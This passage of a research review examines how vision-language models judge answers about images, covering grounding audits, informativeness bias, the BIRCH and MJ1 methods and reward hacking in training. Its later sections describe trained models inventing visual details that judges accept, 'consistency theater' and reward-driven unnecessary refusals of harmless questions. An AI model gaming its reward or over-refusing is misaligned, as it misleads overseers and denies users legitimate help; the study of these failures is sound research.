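Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, argue that tests of this kind can wrongly suggest that a judge isn't using the image. Their audit, GroundJudge, uses worked answers altered to include one false visual claim. For example, if a bar in a chart stands at 40, the original answer reads it correctly, while the altered copy says 60 but is just as fluent. The audit makes two measurements.

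For the grounded-error detection rate (GEDR), the judge scores both answers against the original chart:

GEDR = share of cases in which the correct answer scores higher than the altered one

For the verdict grounding score (VGS), the researchers redraw the bar at 60, which makes the altered answer true. They keep that answer fixed and check whether the judge's verdict on it changes. They then subtract the rate at which the verdict changes when they merely re-encode the image, which shouldn't affect it:

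VGS = P(verdict changes after the edit) − P(verdict changes after re-encoding)

If the edit changes 50 verdicts out of 100 and re-encoding changes 5, the VGS is 0.45. A judge that ignored the image would score 0 on VGS and at most 0.5 on GEDR, provided the two answers read equally well. A perfect judge would score 1 on both. Unlike the image swaps that *MJ1* uses in training, this edit changes which verdict is correct.

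The audit used 100 cases from ChartQA, 104 from HallusionBench, 16 from MathVista and 22 from ScienceQA. The averages in the table cover all four datasets.

| Judge | VGS: ChartQA | HallusionBench | average | GEDR: ChartQA | HallusionBench | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
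| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | −0.05 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

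The averages weight every dataset equally, so the 38 cases from MathVista and ScienceQA account for half of each average. Gemini-3.5-Flash also leads on VGS in the two larger datasets, so its advantage over the older judges doesn't depend on those 38 cases.

VGS is lower than GEDR in almost every case. Khanbayov and Kurban show that, under certain assumptions, the gap has two parts:

GEDR − VGS = (π₁ − π₂) + Δ

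Here π₁ is how often the judge reads the detail correctly in the original image, π₂ is how often it does so after the edit, and Δ is how often re-encoding changes its verdict. Of GPT-4o's gap of 0.22, 0.13 comes from missed edits and 0.09 from unstable verdicts. So a judge may read the original image well and still get a low VGS because it missed the edit.

The formula assumes that the image affects the verdict only through whether the judge's reading of it matches the claim, and that the judge never misreads the original as the false value. The second assumption fails for yes-or-no details, which make up HallusionBench and MathVista, so the split is more reliable for ChartQA.

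Khanbayov and Kurban count six false alarms, cases where VGS is below 0.20 but GEDR is above 0.5, among 36 combinations of judge and dataset. Only two look solid. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a GEDR of 0.71 on HallusionBench, and Llama-3.2-Vision detected the false claim in all 22 ScienceQA cases but had a VGS of zero. The other four had GEDRs between 0.51 and 0.58, too close to 0.5 to prove much with samples of this size.

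The edit did affect Llama's scores. The average score it gave the answers moved by 1.7 points when the image changed, but its verdicts rarely changed because few individual scores crossed the threshold between accepting and rejecting an answer. A low VGS still doesn't prove blindness, but missed edits are only one reason why.

Removing the image is an even cruder test. The four commercial judges changed their verdict in 77% of cases when the researchers blanked the image and in 57% when they swapped in an unrelated one. For the four general-purpose open models, the figures were 24% and 41%. A model may react to the mere absence of an image, for instance by rejecting any answer it can't check. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore don't accept a comparison with and without the image as a measure of grounding. The image reliance score does have one advantage over VGS, which is that it rises only when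 the image makes verdicts more accurate, whereas a judge could get a perfect VGS by being wrong every time.

The audit's results may not apply to everyday photos. The researchers also edited real photographs from the GQA dataset, but they excluded that dataset because human reviewers found only 70% of the edits valid.

### What a small image reliance score means

A small score can result from a weak judge or from the benchmark itself. If nearly every preference can be predicted from the answers' wording alone, even an excellent judge can gain little from the image. One way to tell these causes apart is to compare the gain with the room for improvement. The table makes this comparison for results from Zou and colleagues and from Li and colleagues, with accuracy in percent.

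| Judge and test | Without the image | With the image | Gain in points | Net share of blind errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MLLM-as-a-Judge | 65.5 | 66.5 | 1.0 | 3% |
| GPT-4o, VL-RewardBench | 57.9 | 61.1 | 3.2 | 8% |
| Trained reward model, RLHF-V | 84.3 | 87.0 | 2.7 | 17% |
| Trained reward model, VLFeedback | 82.5 | 87.1 | 4.6 | 26% |
| Trained reward model, POVID | 98.8 | 100.0 | 1.2 | 100% |

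Adding the image produced almost the same gain on POVID and MLLM-as-a-Judge. On POVID, it removed every remaining error, so the gain could not have been larger. But on MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o got about a third of the pairs wrong without the image and almost as many with it.

The image couldn't settle every case in that third, because some preferences are a matter of taste and others are labelling mistakes. But it's hard to believe that these account for nearly all of GPT-4o's errors, especially as its accuracy was only 26.3% when the less informative answer was the better one. Its small score is evidence of a weakness in the judge as well as in the benchmark.

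The score doesn't show whether the judge failed to see the relevant detail or saw it and gave it too little weight. This matters for the choice between methods because a description from the same model is unlikely to help with a detail the model can't see, but might help with one it sees and then neglects. Park and colleagues' results suggest that both problems are common, at least in 7-billion-parameter models.

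It also can't show that a text-only judge would do better. Without a description, a text-only judge sees the same wording and is presumably open to the same bias. The fair comparison is between the gain a native judge gets from the image, over its blind accuracy, and the gain a text-only judge gets from a description. In the model-merging tests, a description added about five points to a small text judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench, slightly more than the image added for any judge in Zou and colleagues' table. The judges and averages differ too much for a firm conclusion, but five points is no longer obviously a poor result.

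### Errors that newer judges miss

Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, tested four newer models at their highest reasoning settings. They took 600 questions about images from seven benchmarks and had Gemini-3.1-Pro write good answers, then make copies with a specific error in each. An altered answer might call a dalmatian a labrador or give a growth rate as 12% instead of 15%. Human reviewers judged 1,253 altered answers to be clearly worse than the originals and another 473 to have harmless changes that shouldn't affect the score.

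The table shows the percentage of errors each judge missed. For single scores, a miss means the altered answer got the same score as the original. In pairwise judging, it means the judge did not pick the original as the sole winner. When the judge had a reference answer, it means the judge gave the altered answer full marks.

| Method | Gemini-3.1-Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
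| Single score, simple prompt | 32.3 | 44.1 | 41.6 | 40.6 |
| Single score, listed criteria | 27.8 | 28.2 | 24.6 | 33.3 |
| Pairwise, simple prompt | 13.1 | 15.7 | 22.8 | 14.3 |
| Pairwise, listed criteria | 11.6 | 15.7 | 14.5 | 13.7 |
| Score with a reference answer | 15.1 | 18.7 | 19.9 | 21.8 |

Pairwise judging looks much better, but the results for harmless changes make it unclear how much of the improvement is real error detection. With the simple pairwise prompt, only 14.6% of harmless changes left Gemini-3.1-Pro's verdict unaffected. If the researchers counted these pairs the same way as pairs with a real error, the model chose the original alone in about 85% of harmless pairs and 87% of pairs with a real error. It may often have been responding to small differences in wording.

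Single scores have a similar problem. GPT-5.4 gave both answers the same score for 44.1% of the real errors and 47.8% of the harmless changes, so its score was almost as likely to change for a harmless change as for a real error. The paper doesn't report blind baselines either, and a judge could catch some of the errors, such as contradictions within an answer, from the text alone. The study is therefore better evidence that the judges are unreliable than that they ignore the image.

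More reasoning improved the scoring of single answers but generally made pairwise verdicts worse. Gemini-3.1-Pro sometimes mentioned an error in its explanation but didn't lower the score, mostly when grading one answer at a time. Reading the explanations as well as the scores caught only slightly more errors.

Khan and colleagues also replaced the reference answers with correct paraphrases. Gemini-3.1-Pro then missed 18.8% of errors instead of 15.1%, and Qwen3.5 missed 23.1% instead of 21.8%. Judges seem to benefit from a reference partly by matching its wording, which they couldn't do with a separately written description.

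### Plausible explanations

Answers often come with an explanation, which gives a judge another reason to trust the text over the image. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 native judges grade 180 answers, of which 96 were wrong and 84 correct. The judges always had the image, but the researchers varied whether the answer came with a supporting explanation.

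With no explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. A plain justification reduced this to 29.7%, and a step-by-step rationale to 28.6%. Deliberately persuasive arguments did no better than plain ones. The explanations also made judges less likely to reject correct answers. With plain justifications, that average fell from 23.3% to 12.6%. Overall accuracy therefore fell by less than two points, so accuracy alone would not show that the judges were accepting many more wrong answers.

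The researchers used signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, d′, from its threshold for rejecting an answer, c:

d′ = z(W) − z(R)  c = ½ [ z(W) + z(R) ]

W is the share of wrong answers rejected, R is the share of right answers rejected, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For a judge with the average rates above, d′ would rise from 0.54 to 0.61 and c would fall from −0.46 to −0.84. The judge would distinguish right answers from wrong ones about as well as before but accept both much more readily. Cai and colleagues found the same pattern across the 14 judges, with a clear shift in c and no clear average change in d′.

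Two of the newer models did not accept more wrong answers when an explanation was added. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and 63.5% to 67.7% with one. GPT-5.6 Luna's rejection rate rose from 28.1% to between 34.4% and 39.3%, although plausible explanations did sway it on a separate set of questions. Other recent models, like the older ones, rejected fewer wrong answers when given an explanation. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 35.4% to about 27%, and Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 40.6% to between 30% and 33%.

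Newer models can use the image better, but not all of them do. When Khanbayov and Kurban ran their audit on Qwen3-VL-8B as a further check, the model had a VGS of 0.04 on ChartQA, far below the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 0.49. *VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark of answers meant to help visually impaired people, tests whether judges can identify the type of failure in an answer. When an answer had one planted failure, GPT-5.4 identified its type 52.6% of the time and Qwen3-VL-8B did so 24.6% of the time.

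Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge in Cai and colleagues' test, accepted more than a third of the wrong answers when they came without any explanation that could mislead it. The newest commercial model with an image reliance score in Zou and colleagues' tests is Gemini-2.5-Flash, so their finding that judges barely use the image may not hold for the strongest judges of late 2026. Developers can easily check their own judge by running it on the same answer pairs with and without the image, and reporting separate results for pairs where the less informative answer is better.

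## Whether describing and looking together work better

The third view is that a judge should have both the image and text about it. Some vision-language judges can detect a detail but don't use it when they compare answers, and describing the detail in text might correct that. Keeping the image means no evidence is lost. But most ways of adding text have made little difference, and some have made judges worse.

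### Extra steps and plain captions

In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested judges with extra analysis steps on the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark. With the standard prompt, the judge wrote a brief analysis of the answers and then a verdict. With the extra steps, it first worked through the image and question together, then the image, then the question, so it had its own account of the image and its own response to the question before it compared the answers. The table shows averages over ten datasets (nine for Gemini's standard prompt and for GPT-4V's ranking with extra steps). Scoring is measured by correlation with human grades, where higher is better, and ranking by a distance, where lower is better.

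| Judge | Prompt | Scoring | Pairs, ties allowed | Pairs, no ties | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | Standard | 0.557 | 0.683 | 0.806 | 0.325 |
| GPT-4V | Extra steps | 0.299 | 0.563 | 0.728 | 0.419 |
| Gemini | Standard | 0.299 | 0.609 | 0.723 | 0.400 |
| Gemini | Extra steps | 0.144 | 0.291 | 0.377 | 0.509 |

GPT-4V's accuracy on pairs without ties fell by 1 to 19 points on every dataset. Gemini's fell so far that the longer prompt may have caused it to misinterpret the task as well as the images. The exact size of the drops is uncertain because the researchers ran the longer prompt only on a selected subset.

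The extra steps did reduce hallucinations in the judges' analyses, by 28% to 36% in pairwise judging. Chen and colleagues suggest that the remaining hallucinations did more damage, because a mistake in an early step carries over into the verdict. But the evidence for the reduction is weak. The researchers measured it on hard cases that they had chosen partly because the judges had hallucinated on them, and some of those hallucinations would probably have disappeared on any second attempt. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/39, so there were probably only 39 cases.

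Zou and colleagues ran a simpler test in 2026. The judge captioned the image, then had both the image and the caption in its prompt when it compared the answers. GPT-4o's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge fell from 66.45% to 65.79%, or about 50 fewer correct judgments out of 7,756 pairs. Across eight judges and two benchmarks, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 1.5 and averaged close to zero.

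A caption written before the judge reads the answers often leaves out the detail on which the answers differ, as it did with the park's name. Such a caption gives the judge more text to read without helping it decide.

### How BIRCH works

Zou and colleagues designed their own method, BIRCH, so that the added text covers everything the answers claim. It has three steps.

1. The judge receives the image, the question and both answers, with a warning that the answers may be wrong. It rewrites each answer, changing only what conflicts with the image or goes beyond it, and notes what it removed and why.
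2. It merges the two corrected answers into one text, the anchor. Where both answers make the same point, it keeps the more accurate and detailed version.
3. It compares the original answers with the anchor and picks the better one. It still has the image at this stage.

In one example, an answer identifies an aircraft as a Boeing 747. The corrected version calls it a commercial airliner and adds that the exact model can't be confirmed. Comparing the two answers allows the judge to detect that "Boeing 747" is unsupported.

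The researchers also had the judge write its own reference answer without seeing the candidates, then compare them with it. This worked in the park-bench case, but it can make a judge too strict. Asked what some red street signs meant, GPT-4o wrote in its reference answer that they were "No Entry" signs but left out that they stood at the start of the street. It therefore treated that detail as speculation and rejected the better answer.

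The table compares the three kinds of text. The GPT-4o columns give accuracy in percent, and the other columns give the average change in points across all eight judges.

| Text added to the image | MLLM-as-a-Judge: GPT-4o | average change | VL-RewardBench: GPT-4o | average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.45 | – | 61.12 | – |
| Caption | 65.79 | 0.0 | 59.36 | +0.2 |
| Own reference answer | 65.14 | −0.4 | 60.42 | +1.0 |
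| BIRCH anchor | 75.78 | +5.9 | 66.95 | +4.0 |

BIRCH improved every judge on both benchmarks. All three methods add one pass before the verdict, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain.

### Where BIRCH's gains come from

BIRCH helps most where informativeness bias, the preference for the more detailed answer even when it's wrong, causes the most errors. The next table splits the MLLM-as-a-Judge results by whether people preferred the more informative answer. It gives accuracy in percent, with the change from the standard prompt in brackets.

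| Judge and method | Preferred answer more informative | Preferred answer less informative | Remaining bias in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, own reference | 80.7 (−4.6) | 31.8 (+5.5) | 48.9 |
| GPT-4o, BIRCH | 90.1 (+4.8) | 45.3 (+19.0) | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, BIRCH | 86.6 (+4.4) | 50.7 (+21.4) | 35.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, BIRCH | 83.4 (+3.5) | 52.0 (+12.7) | 31.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, BIRCH | 82.9 (+2.5) | 46.2 (+12.9) | 36.7 |
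| Phi-4-multimodal, BIRCH | 71.9 (+3.3) | 44.4 (+5.3) | 27.5 |

The less informative answer is the preferred one in 32% of pairs. For GPT-4o, BIRCH's effect on overall accuracy is therefore:

0.68 × 4.8 + 0.32 × 19.0 ≈ 9.3 points

About two thirds of this comes from the pairs where detail is misleading. The reference answer also helped on those pairs, but it cost more on the others:

0.68 × (−4.6) + 0.32 × 5.5 ≈ −1.4 points

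The anchor avoids that problem because it keeps the correct details. A judge comparing an answer with the anchor has no basis for rejecting a true statement just because the text doesn't mention it.

BIRCH leaves a lot of the bias in place. Even with it, GPT-4o chooses correctly less than half the time when the less informative answer is better. One reason may be that the anchor takes most of its content from the more detailed answer, so it tends to resemble that answer more closely. Zou and colleagues also show a case where the anchor was accurate and the judge still preferred the more informative answer.

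Weaker models gain less. LLaVA-1.5-13B improved by only 3.3 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge and 2.6 on VL-RewardBench, partly because it is worse at correcting answers. When GPT-5 scored texts for correctness, the original answers averaged 3.1 and 3.2, while LLaVA's anchors averaged 3.7 and Gemini-2.5-Flash's averaged 4.4. Phi-4-multimodal gains less because it has less bias to correct.

The method also roughly doubles the time per verdict, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B on one A100 processor. Developers can reuse a general description for many answers, but each anchor belongs to one pair, so comparing 16 answers to the same question in every possible pairing would take 120 anchors.

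Zou and colleagues don't report how many of the labels in these tests they corrected by hand, or how the methods score on the original labels. The corrections may have increased BIRCH's advantage somewhat, because people looking for labels that contradict the image will mostly find pairs where correctness should have decided the verdict, and BIRCH is designed for those pairs. Still, every method used the same corrected labels, so the comparison isn't obviously unfair.

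### MJ1 describes the image before checking the claims

*MJ1*, a judge from the AI company Haize Labs, also writes a text about the image before it decides, but it starts with a description. It produces its output in five parts:

1. observations of what each image shows
2. checkable claims from each answer
3. a verdict on whether each claim fits the observations
4. an evaluation of both answers against criteria such as accuracy and completeness
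5. a score from 1 to 10 for each answer, with no ties.

The developers put the observations first because vision-language models pay less attention to the image as their output gets longer. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) provides some support for this. In 16,000 human-checked captions, inaccurate descriptions were more common towards the end of the caption. When the researchers turned the objects in captions into separate statements and asked the model about each one, its answers were more accurate than the captions.

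That second result supports checking each claim against the image more than it supports describing the image first. The MJ1 prompt has the judge check claims against its observations. If the observations of the kitchen shelf don't mention the label on the cumin jar, the judge has the same problem as a text-only judge with a general description. It could look at the image again, but the prompt doesn't include that instruction.

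The developers first tested the prompt without any training, on 500 pairs from each of two tasks in Multimodal RewardBench 2. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, their base model.

| Prompt | Image editing | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended comparison | 62.4 | 53.4 |
| Five-part chain | 66.2 | 55.1 |
| Gain in points | 3.8 | 1.7 |

With 500 pairs, the 95% margin of error on each gain is about 6 points if we treat the two results as independent. Both prompts were tested on the same pairs, so the true margin is probably smaller. If the verdicts differed on a fifth of the pairs, for example, it would be about 4 points. The 3.8-point gain would then be borderline, and the 1.7-point gain, which is eight or nine pairs, could easily be chance.

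The base model's results on the full benchmark are another reason for caution. It scored 59.5% on image editing and 57.3% on reasoning, which differ from the open-ended results by three to four points. Changing the sample and the ordinary prompt therefore had about as much effect as adding the chain.

No ablation isolates the step of describing the image. The developers compared the whole chain with an open-ended prompt, so any gain could also come from listing the claims, checking them or working through the criteria. Comparing the full chain with a version that lists and checks the claims without first describing the image would show whether the description matters.

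### What MJ1's training rewards

The developers then trained the model on about 70,000 examples, first by imitation and then with reinforcement learning. The reward in the second stage was:

reward = format + correctness + consistency

The format reward is worth up to 0.2, and the other two rewards are worth 0 or 1. To measure consistency, the developers swap the two answers in the prompt and in the judge's notes, delete its evaluation and scores, and have it write those parts again. The judge earns the point if it still prefers the same answer. Before the developers added this reward, the judge chose the first answer about twice as often as the second during training. Afterwards, it chose them almost equally often.

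A correct, consistent verdict in the right format receives a reward of 2.2. According to the developers, the reward is 1.2 if the verdict is wrong but stays the same after the swap, or if it is correct but changes. So consistency is mainly a check on position bias. The swap reuses the original observations, and nothing in the reward compares them with the image directly. The developers acknowledge that a model could in principle earn the reward through "consistency theater", notes that agree with each other but are unrelated to the image.

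The paper offers one test as evidence that this isn't what happens. The untrained model was given the correct images, images from other examples, or a blank grey square. Consistency was highest with the correct images and lowest with the wrong ones, and accuracy fell close to chance with either the wrong images or the blank square. Consistency may have been higher with the blank square than with the wrong images because the model invented observations that fit the answers, whereas accurate observations of a wrong image would contradict them.

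This shows that the observations affect the verdict, but not that writing them down helps, because there was no comparison with a judge that had the images but wrote no observations. The accuracy result is also weak evidence about text answers. In the editing task the answers are images, so blanking or shuffling them removes what the judge is supposed to compare.

MJ1 uses only 3 billion parameters at a time, but after training it scored 77.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, compared with 58.5% for its base model and 76.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. On reasoning, the closest task to scoring text answers, it scored 76.4% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 79.5%. The developers didn't train a version without the chain or without the consistency reward, so we don't know how much of the 18.5-point improvement would have come from the labelled data alone.

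### When the description and the image disagree

A judge given both an image and a description has to decide which to believe when they conflict. *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language models by adding a short text to questions about images. In one condition, GPT-4o wrote the text to support a wrong answer. The prompt warned the models that the text might contain errors. The table gives accuracy in percent.

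| Model | Photos: image only | with false text | Documents: image only | with false text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 68.2 | 87.0 | 84.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 70.8 | 85.0 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8 | 51.6 | 69.4 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 50.8 | 90.5 | 57.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 28.7 | 53.6 | 10.0 |

Even Qwen2-VL-7B, the most accurate model on both tasks without the text, lost more than 30 points on each when the text was added. Instructions made little difference. The model followed the text in 16.8% of conflicts between the text and the image when told to focus on the text, and in 14.2% when told to focus on the image. Placing the text before the image made the problem worse.

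BIRCH's final prompt instead introduces the anchor as "a reliable and accurate reference answer". This wording probably helps when the anchor is right, since the method depends on the judge using it, but when the anchor is wrong, the wording encourages the judge to rely on the anchor over the image.

Newer models are better at following the image when the text contradicts it, though not all of them are. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to describe scientific figures whose captions contained two or three false claims. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly followed the figure, while Phi-4-multimodal followed it for only 5% of the false claims.

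Even so, the false captions improved the descriptions compared with no caption, raising scores from 89.6 to 91.3 for GPT-5.2 and from 59.5 to 61.7 for Phi-4, on a scale of 0 to 100. Most of each caption was true, and the score covers everything in the figure, so the true parts outweighed the errors. But if a judge is comparing two answers that differ on one of the false claims, believing the caption makes its whole verdict wrong.

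In a simpler setting, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, paired images with wrong captions, such as a photo of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat". They asked four 7-billion-parameter models what the image showed or what the caption said. Nearly all did worse than when they had only one source, but they favored different sources. LLaVA-OneVision and InstructBLIP tended to report the image even when asked about the caption, while Qwen2.5-VL often reported the caption when asked about the image on two sets of small, low-resolution images.

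A simple classifier could nevertheless detect from the models' final layers, with almost perfect accuracy, whether the sources conflicted. So a model can encode a conflict internally and still answer from the wrong source, much as a native judge can detect a false detail and still prefer the answer that contains it.

In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, the same team (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2026) tested 11 models. Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B almost always reported the source they were asked about, while many smaller models often confused the image and the caption. In three of the best models, removing the labels that marked the image and the caption barely affected accuracy on questions about the image, but accuracy on questions about the caption fell to around chance. Without a label, a caption is just more text in the prompt. Judges have even more text to keep apart,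 because their prompts contain a question and two answers as well as a description, so it's probably worth labelling each part clearly.

### Descriptions that repeat the judge's mistakes

If a judge misreads a detail in an image, it will probably make the same mistake when it describes the image. The description then seems to confirm the misreading.

Zou and colleagues give an example with a bar chart of likes on TikTok. The correct figure for one user was 5,200 million, but one of the answers put it at 5.2 million. When GPT-4o wrote the anchor, it copied the wrong figure instead of correcting it, then chose the wrong answer because it matched the anchor.

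Some misreadings come from what a model expects to see. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) studied 11 open models on images that contradict such expectations. Whether a model followed the image or its expectation depended on how clear the image was and how strong the expectation was. Blurring the unexpected object made the models rely on the image less, but none of the edits tested on clean images made them rely on it more. Asking the same model to look again may therefore produce the same mistake.

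A model may also invent a detail it can't read. When Oamen and colleagues blurred a chart label that said "Academic Funding", GPT-5.2 reported it as "Customer Support", a category that wasn't in the chart. It invented content in 96% of such cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed uncertainty in 71%. In a written description, an invented label looks the same as one the model read. A model that expresses uncertainty may therefore be a better describer, even if it's slightly worse at describing clear images.

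A separate describer might not share the judge's mistakes. Suppose a yes-or-no detail decides the verdict, and the judge and the describer each read it correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on 68% of images, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time (0.64 ÷ 0.68). When they disagree, a judge that can't tell who is right has to guess, so its overall accuracy is still 80%:

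0.64 + 0.32 × 0.50 = 0.80

In this example, a second reader of the same quality shows which verdicts to distrust but doesn't make the judge more accurate. A majority vote among three such readers would be right 90% of the time. Real models have similar training data and make some of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

None of the studies discussed here measures how accurately a vision-language judge evaluates text answers when it also gets a description from a different vision-language model. The closest tests cover other tasks. *AJ-Bench* (2026) gave judges of office software tasks a screenshot, a text listing of what was on the screen, or both. The software produces the listing, so it doesn't share the judge's visual errors. Using both worked best for Excel, but the screenshot alone was best for Word, and for PowerPoint the listing alone did about as well as both. Adding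 accurate text from an independent source therefore doesn't always help, perhaps because it gives the judge more irrelevant material to read.

Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, tested agreement between judges that choose among generated images. Keeping only the choices that a weaker second judge agreed with preserved the first judge's mistakes. For a small judge with strong position bias, keeping only the choices that stayed the same when the images were reordered worked better. The same filter mostly discarded good choices from a larger judge with little position bias. A second opinion therefore has to address the kind of mistake the judge makes.

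### Which text is worth adding

The best-supported combination is to have a strong native judge check what the answers claim and write down the result before it decides. BIRCH does this and shows the clearest gains. Captions and reference answers written without seeing the candidates don't reliably help, and *MJ1* hasn't shown how much its description contributes. BIRCH most helps judges with good vision and a strong preference for detail, such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.2-Vision-90B. Gemini-2.5-Pro, the most accurate judge on MLLM-as-a-Judge with the standard prompt, still gained 5.7 points there and 3.9 on VL-RewardBench, so BIRCH may also help more recent models, but that needs testing.

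BIRCH's results would be easier to interpret if a further experiment had the judge write the anchor without seeing the image. The judge could still fix contradictions and remove suspicious claims. If accuracy rose almost as much as it does with the image, most of the gain would come from reading the answers more carefully rather than from checking them against the image.

The other experiment would use the image to write the anchor but remove it for the final comparison, leaving a text-only judge with an answer-aware description. If accuracy held up, developers could have a vision-language model check the claims and a stronger language model make the decision. If accuracy fell, that would be good evidence that a judge still needs the image even when it has a description of everything the answers mention.

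## Which reward holds up when a model is trained on it

On a benchmark, a judge compares answers collected in advance. In training, the model keeps writing new answers, and the ones the judge scores well become more likely. If the judge overrates some kind of answer, the model will tend to find it and write more of it. The model's reward then rises without the model getting better at the intended task, which is called reward hacking.

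### Choosing an answer and training on the score

Benchmark accuracy is a good guide to how well a judge chooses among answers a model has already written. Li and colleagues, who built VL-RewardBench, had judges pick the best of several answers to questions from MMMU-Pro, a hard exam-style test. The judges' accuracy on VL-RewardBench correlated strongly (above 0.9) with the accuracy of the answers they picked.

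A judge's errors matter more in training than when the judge only picks the best of several answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a kind of invented detail that the judge always scores highest. A developer who uses the judge to pick the best of 16 answers will get such an answer for about 1.6% of questions, so the harm is small. A training run that samples eight answers to each of 10,000 questions would produce about 80 of them even if the model never changed. But each high score makes that kind of detail more likely, and by the end it may appear in nearly every answer. A benchmark of ordinary answers contains too few of these cases for the problem to noticeably affect the judge's measured accuracy.

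Picking the best of many candidates can cause similar trouble, as it did when the standard RLHF-V reward model chose from 64 answers.

Small biases can also have large effects. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the main training method in the studies below, samples a group of answers to the same question. To calculate each answer's advantage, it subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation, as in the training of R1-Reward. If seven answers get a reward of 0.60 and the eighth gets 0.61, the eighth has an advantage of about 2.6, the same as if the rewards were 0 and 1. A judge that slightly favours an invented detail can therefore affect training as much as one that strongly favours it, as long as the answers are otherwise equal. Some versions of GRPO avoid this by leaving out the division.

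### What happens as an answer gains detail

The kitchen shelf in the earlier example holds eleven jars, one labelled "cumin", and no clock. The description mentions only eleven glass jars on a wooden shelf. During training, the model's answer to "What is on the shelf?" gradually gets longer.

| Stage | Detail added to the answer | Text-only judge with the description | Native judge |
|---|---|---|---|
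| Early | There are eleven jars (true) | Can confirm it | Can count the jars |
| Middle | One label reads "cumin" (true) | Has no evidence | Can read the label |
| Late | One lid has a small dent (false) | Has no evidence | Can check, but may accept it |
| End | A clock hangs above the shelf (false) | Has no evidence | Can check, but may accept it |

The text-only judge has no evidence about the cumin label, the dent or the clock. If it is told to accept claims that the description doesn't mention, the model can invent anything the description doesn't cover without being penalized. If it is told to reject them, the model learns to leave out the cumin label as well as the dent and the clock, and its answers shrink towards what a describer would have written. An answer-aware description could settle all three claims, but the developer would need a new one for every sampled answer.

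The native judge can check every claim, but it often prefers the more informative answer even when some of the detail is wrong. Suppose a false detail gains one point if the judge accepts it and loses three if the judge catches it. With a probability p of being caught, the average gain is:

(1 − p) − 3p = 1 − 4p

Inventing details raises the model's average reward if the judge catches fewer than a quarter of them. A judge that catches 60% of false details overall may catch only 10% of invented dents. The model would then learn to invent dents, so the 60% average would be a poor guide to how well the reward holds up in training.

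### Visual checks based on keywords

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. They compared three rewards:

- **Outcome-only:** a program checks whether the model refused and compares that with a label for how risky the question is.
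- **Answer-aware:** the program also measures how many words from a reference answer appear in the model's answer.
- **Evidence-aware:** the program also compares the answer with a stored list of about 19 things visible in the image. It adds points for mentioning them and subtracts points for words that are in neither the list nor the reference answer.

The last of these is a crude form of describe-then-judge that uses a list instead of a description and a word-matching program instead of a language model.

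After training, Qwen3-VL-235B evaluated the answers, given the image, the risk label and the reference answer. It marked an answer as hacking if, for example, the trained model ignored the question, refused without good reason or used a stock phrase. The table shows the percentage of answers marked as hacking on 320 test questions.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
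| Answer-aware | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Evidence-aware, keyword check | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

The outcome-only reward encourages unnecessary refusals because a wrong decision on a risky question is penalized twice as heavily as one on a harmless question. An uncertain model therefore gets a higher expected reward by refusing whenever it estimates the chance of risk at above one in three. Larger models hacked the reward less, but the evaluator still scored 54.9% of the 32B model's answers lower than those from before reinforcement learning. With the answer-aware reward, that share was 26.4%.

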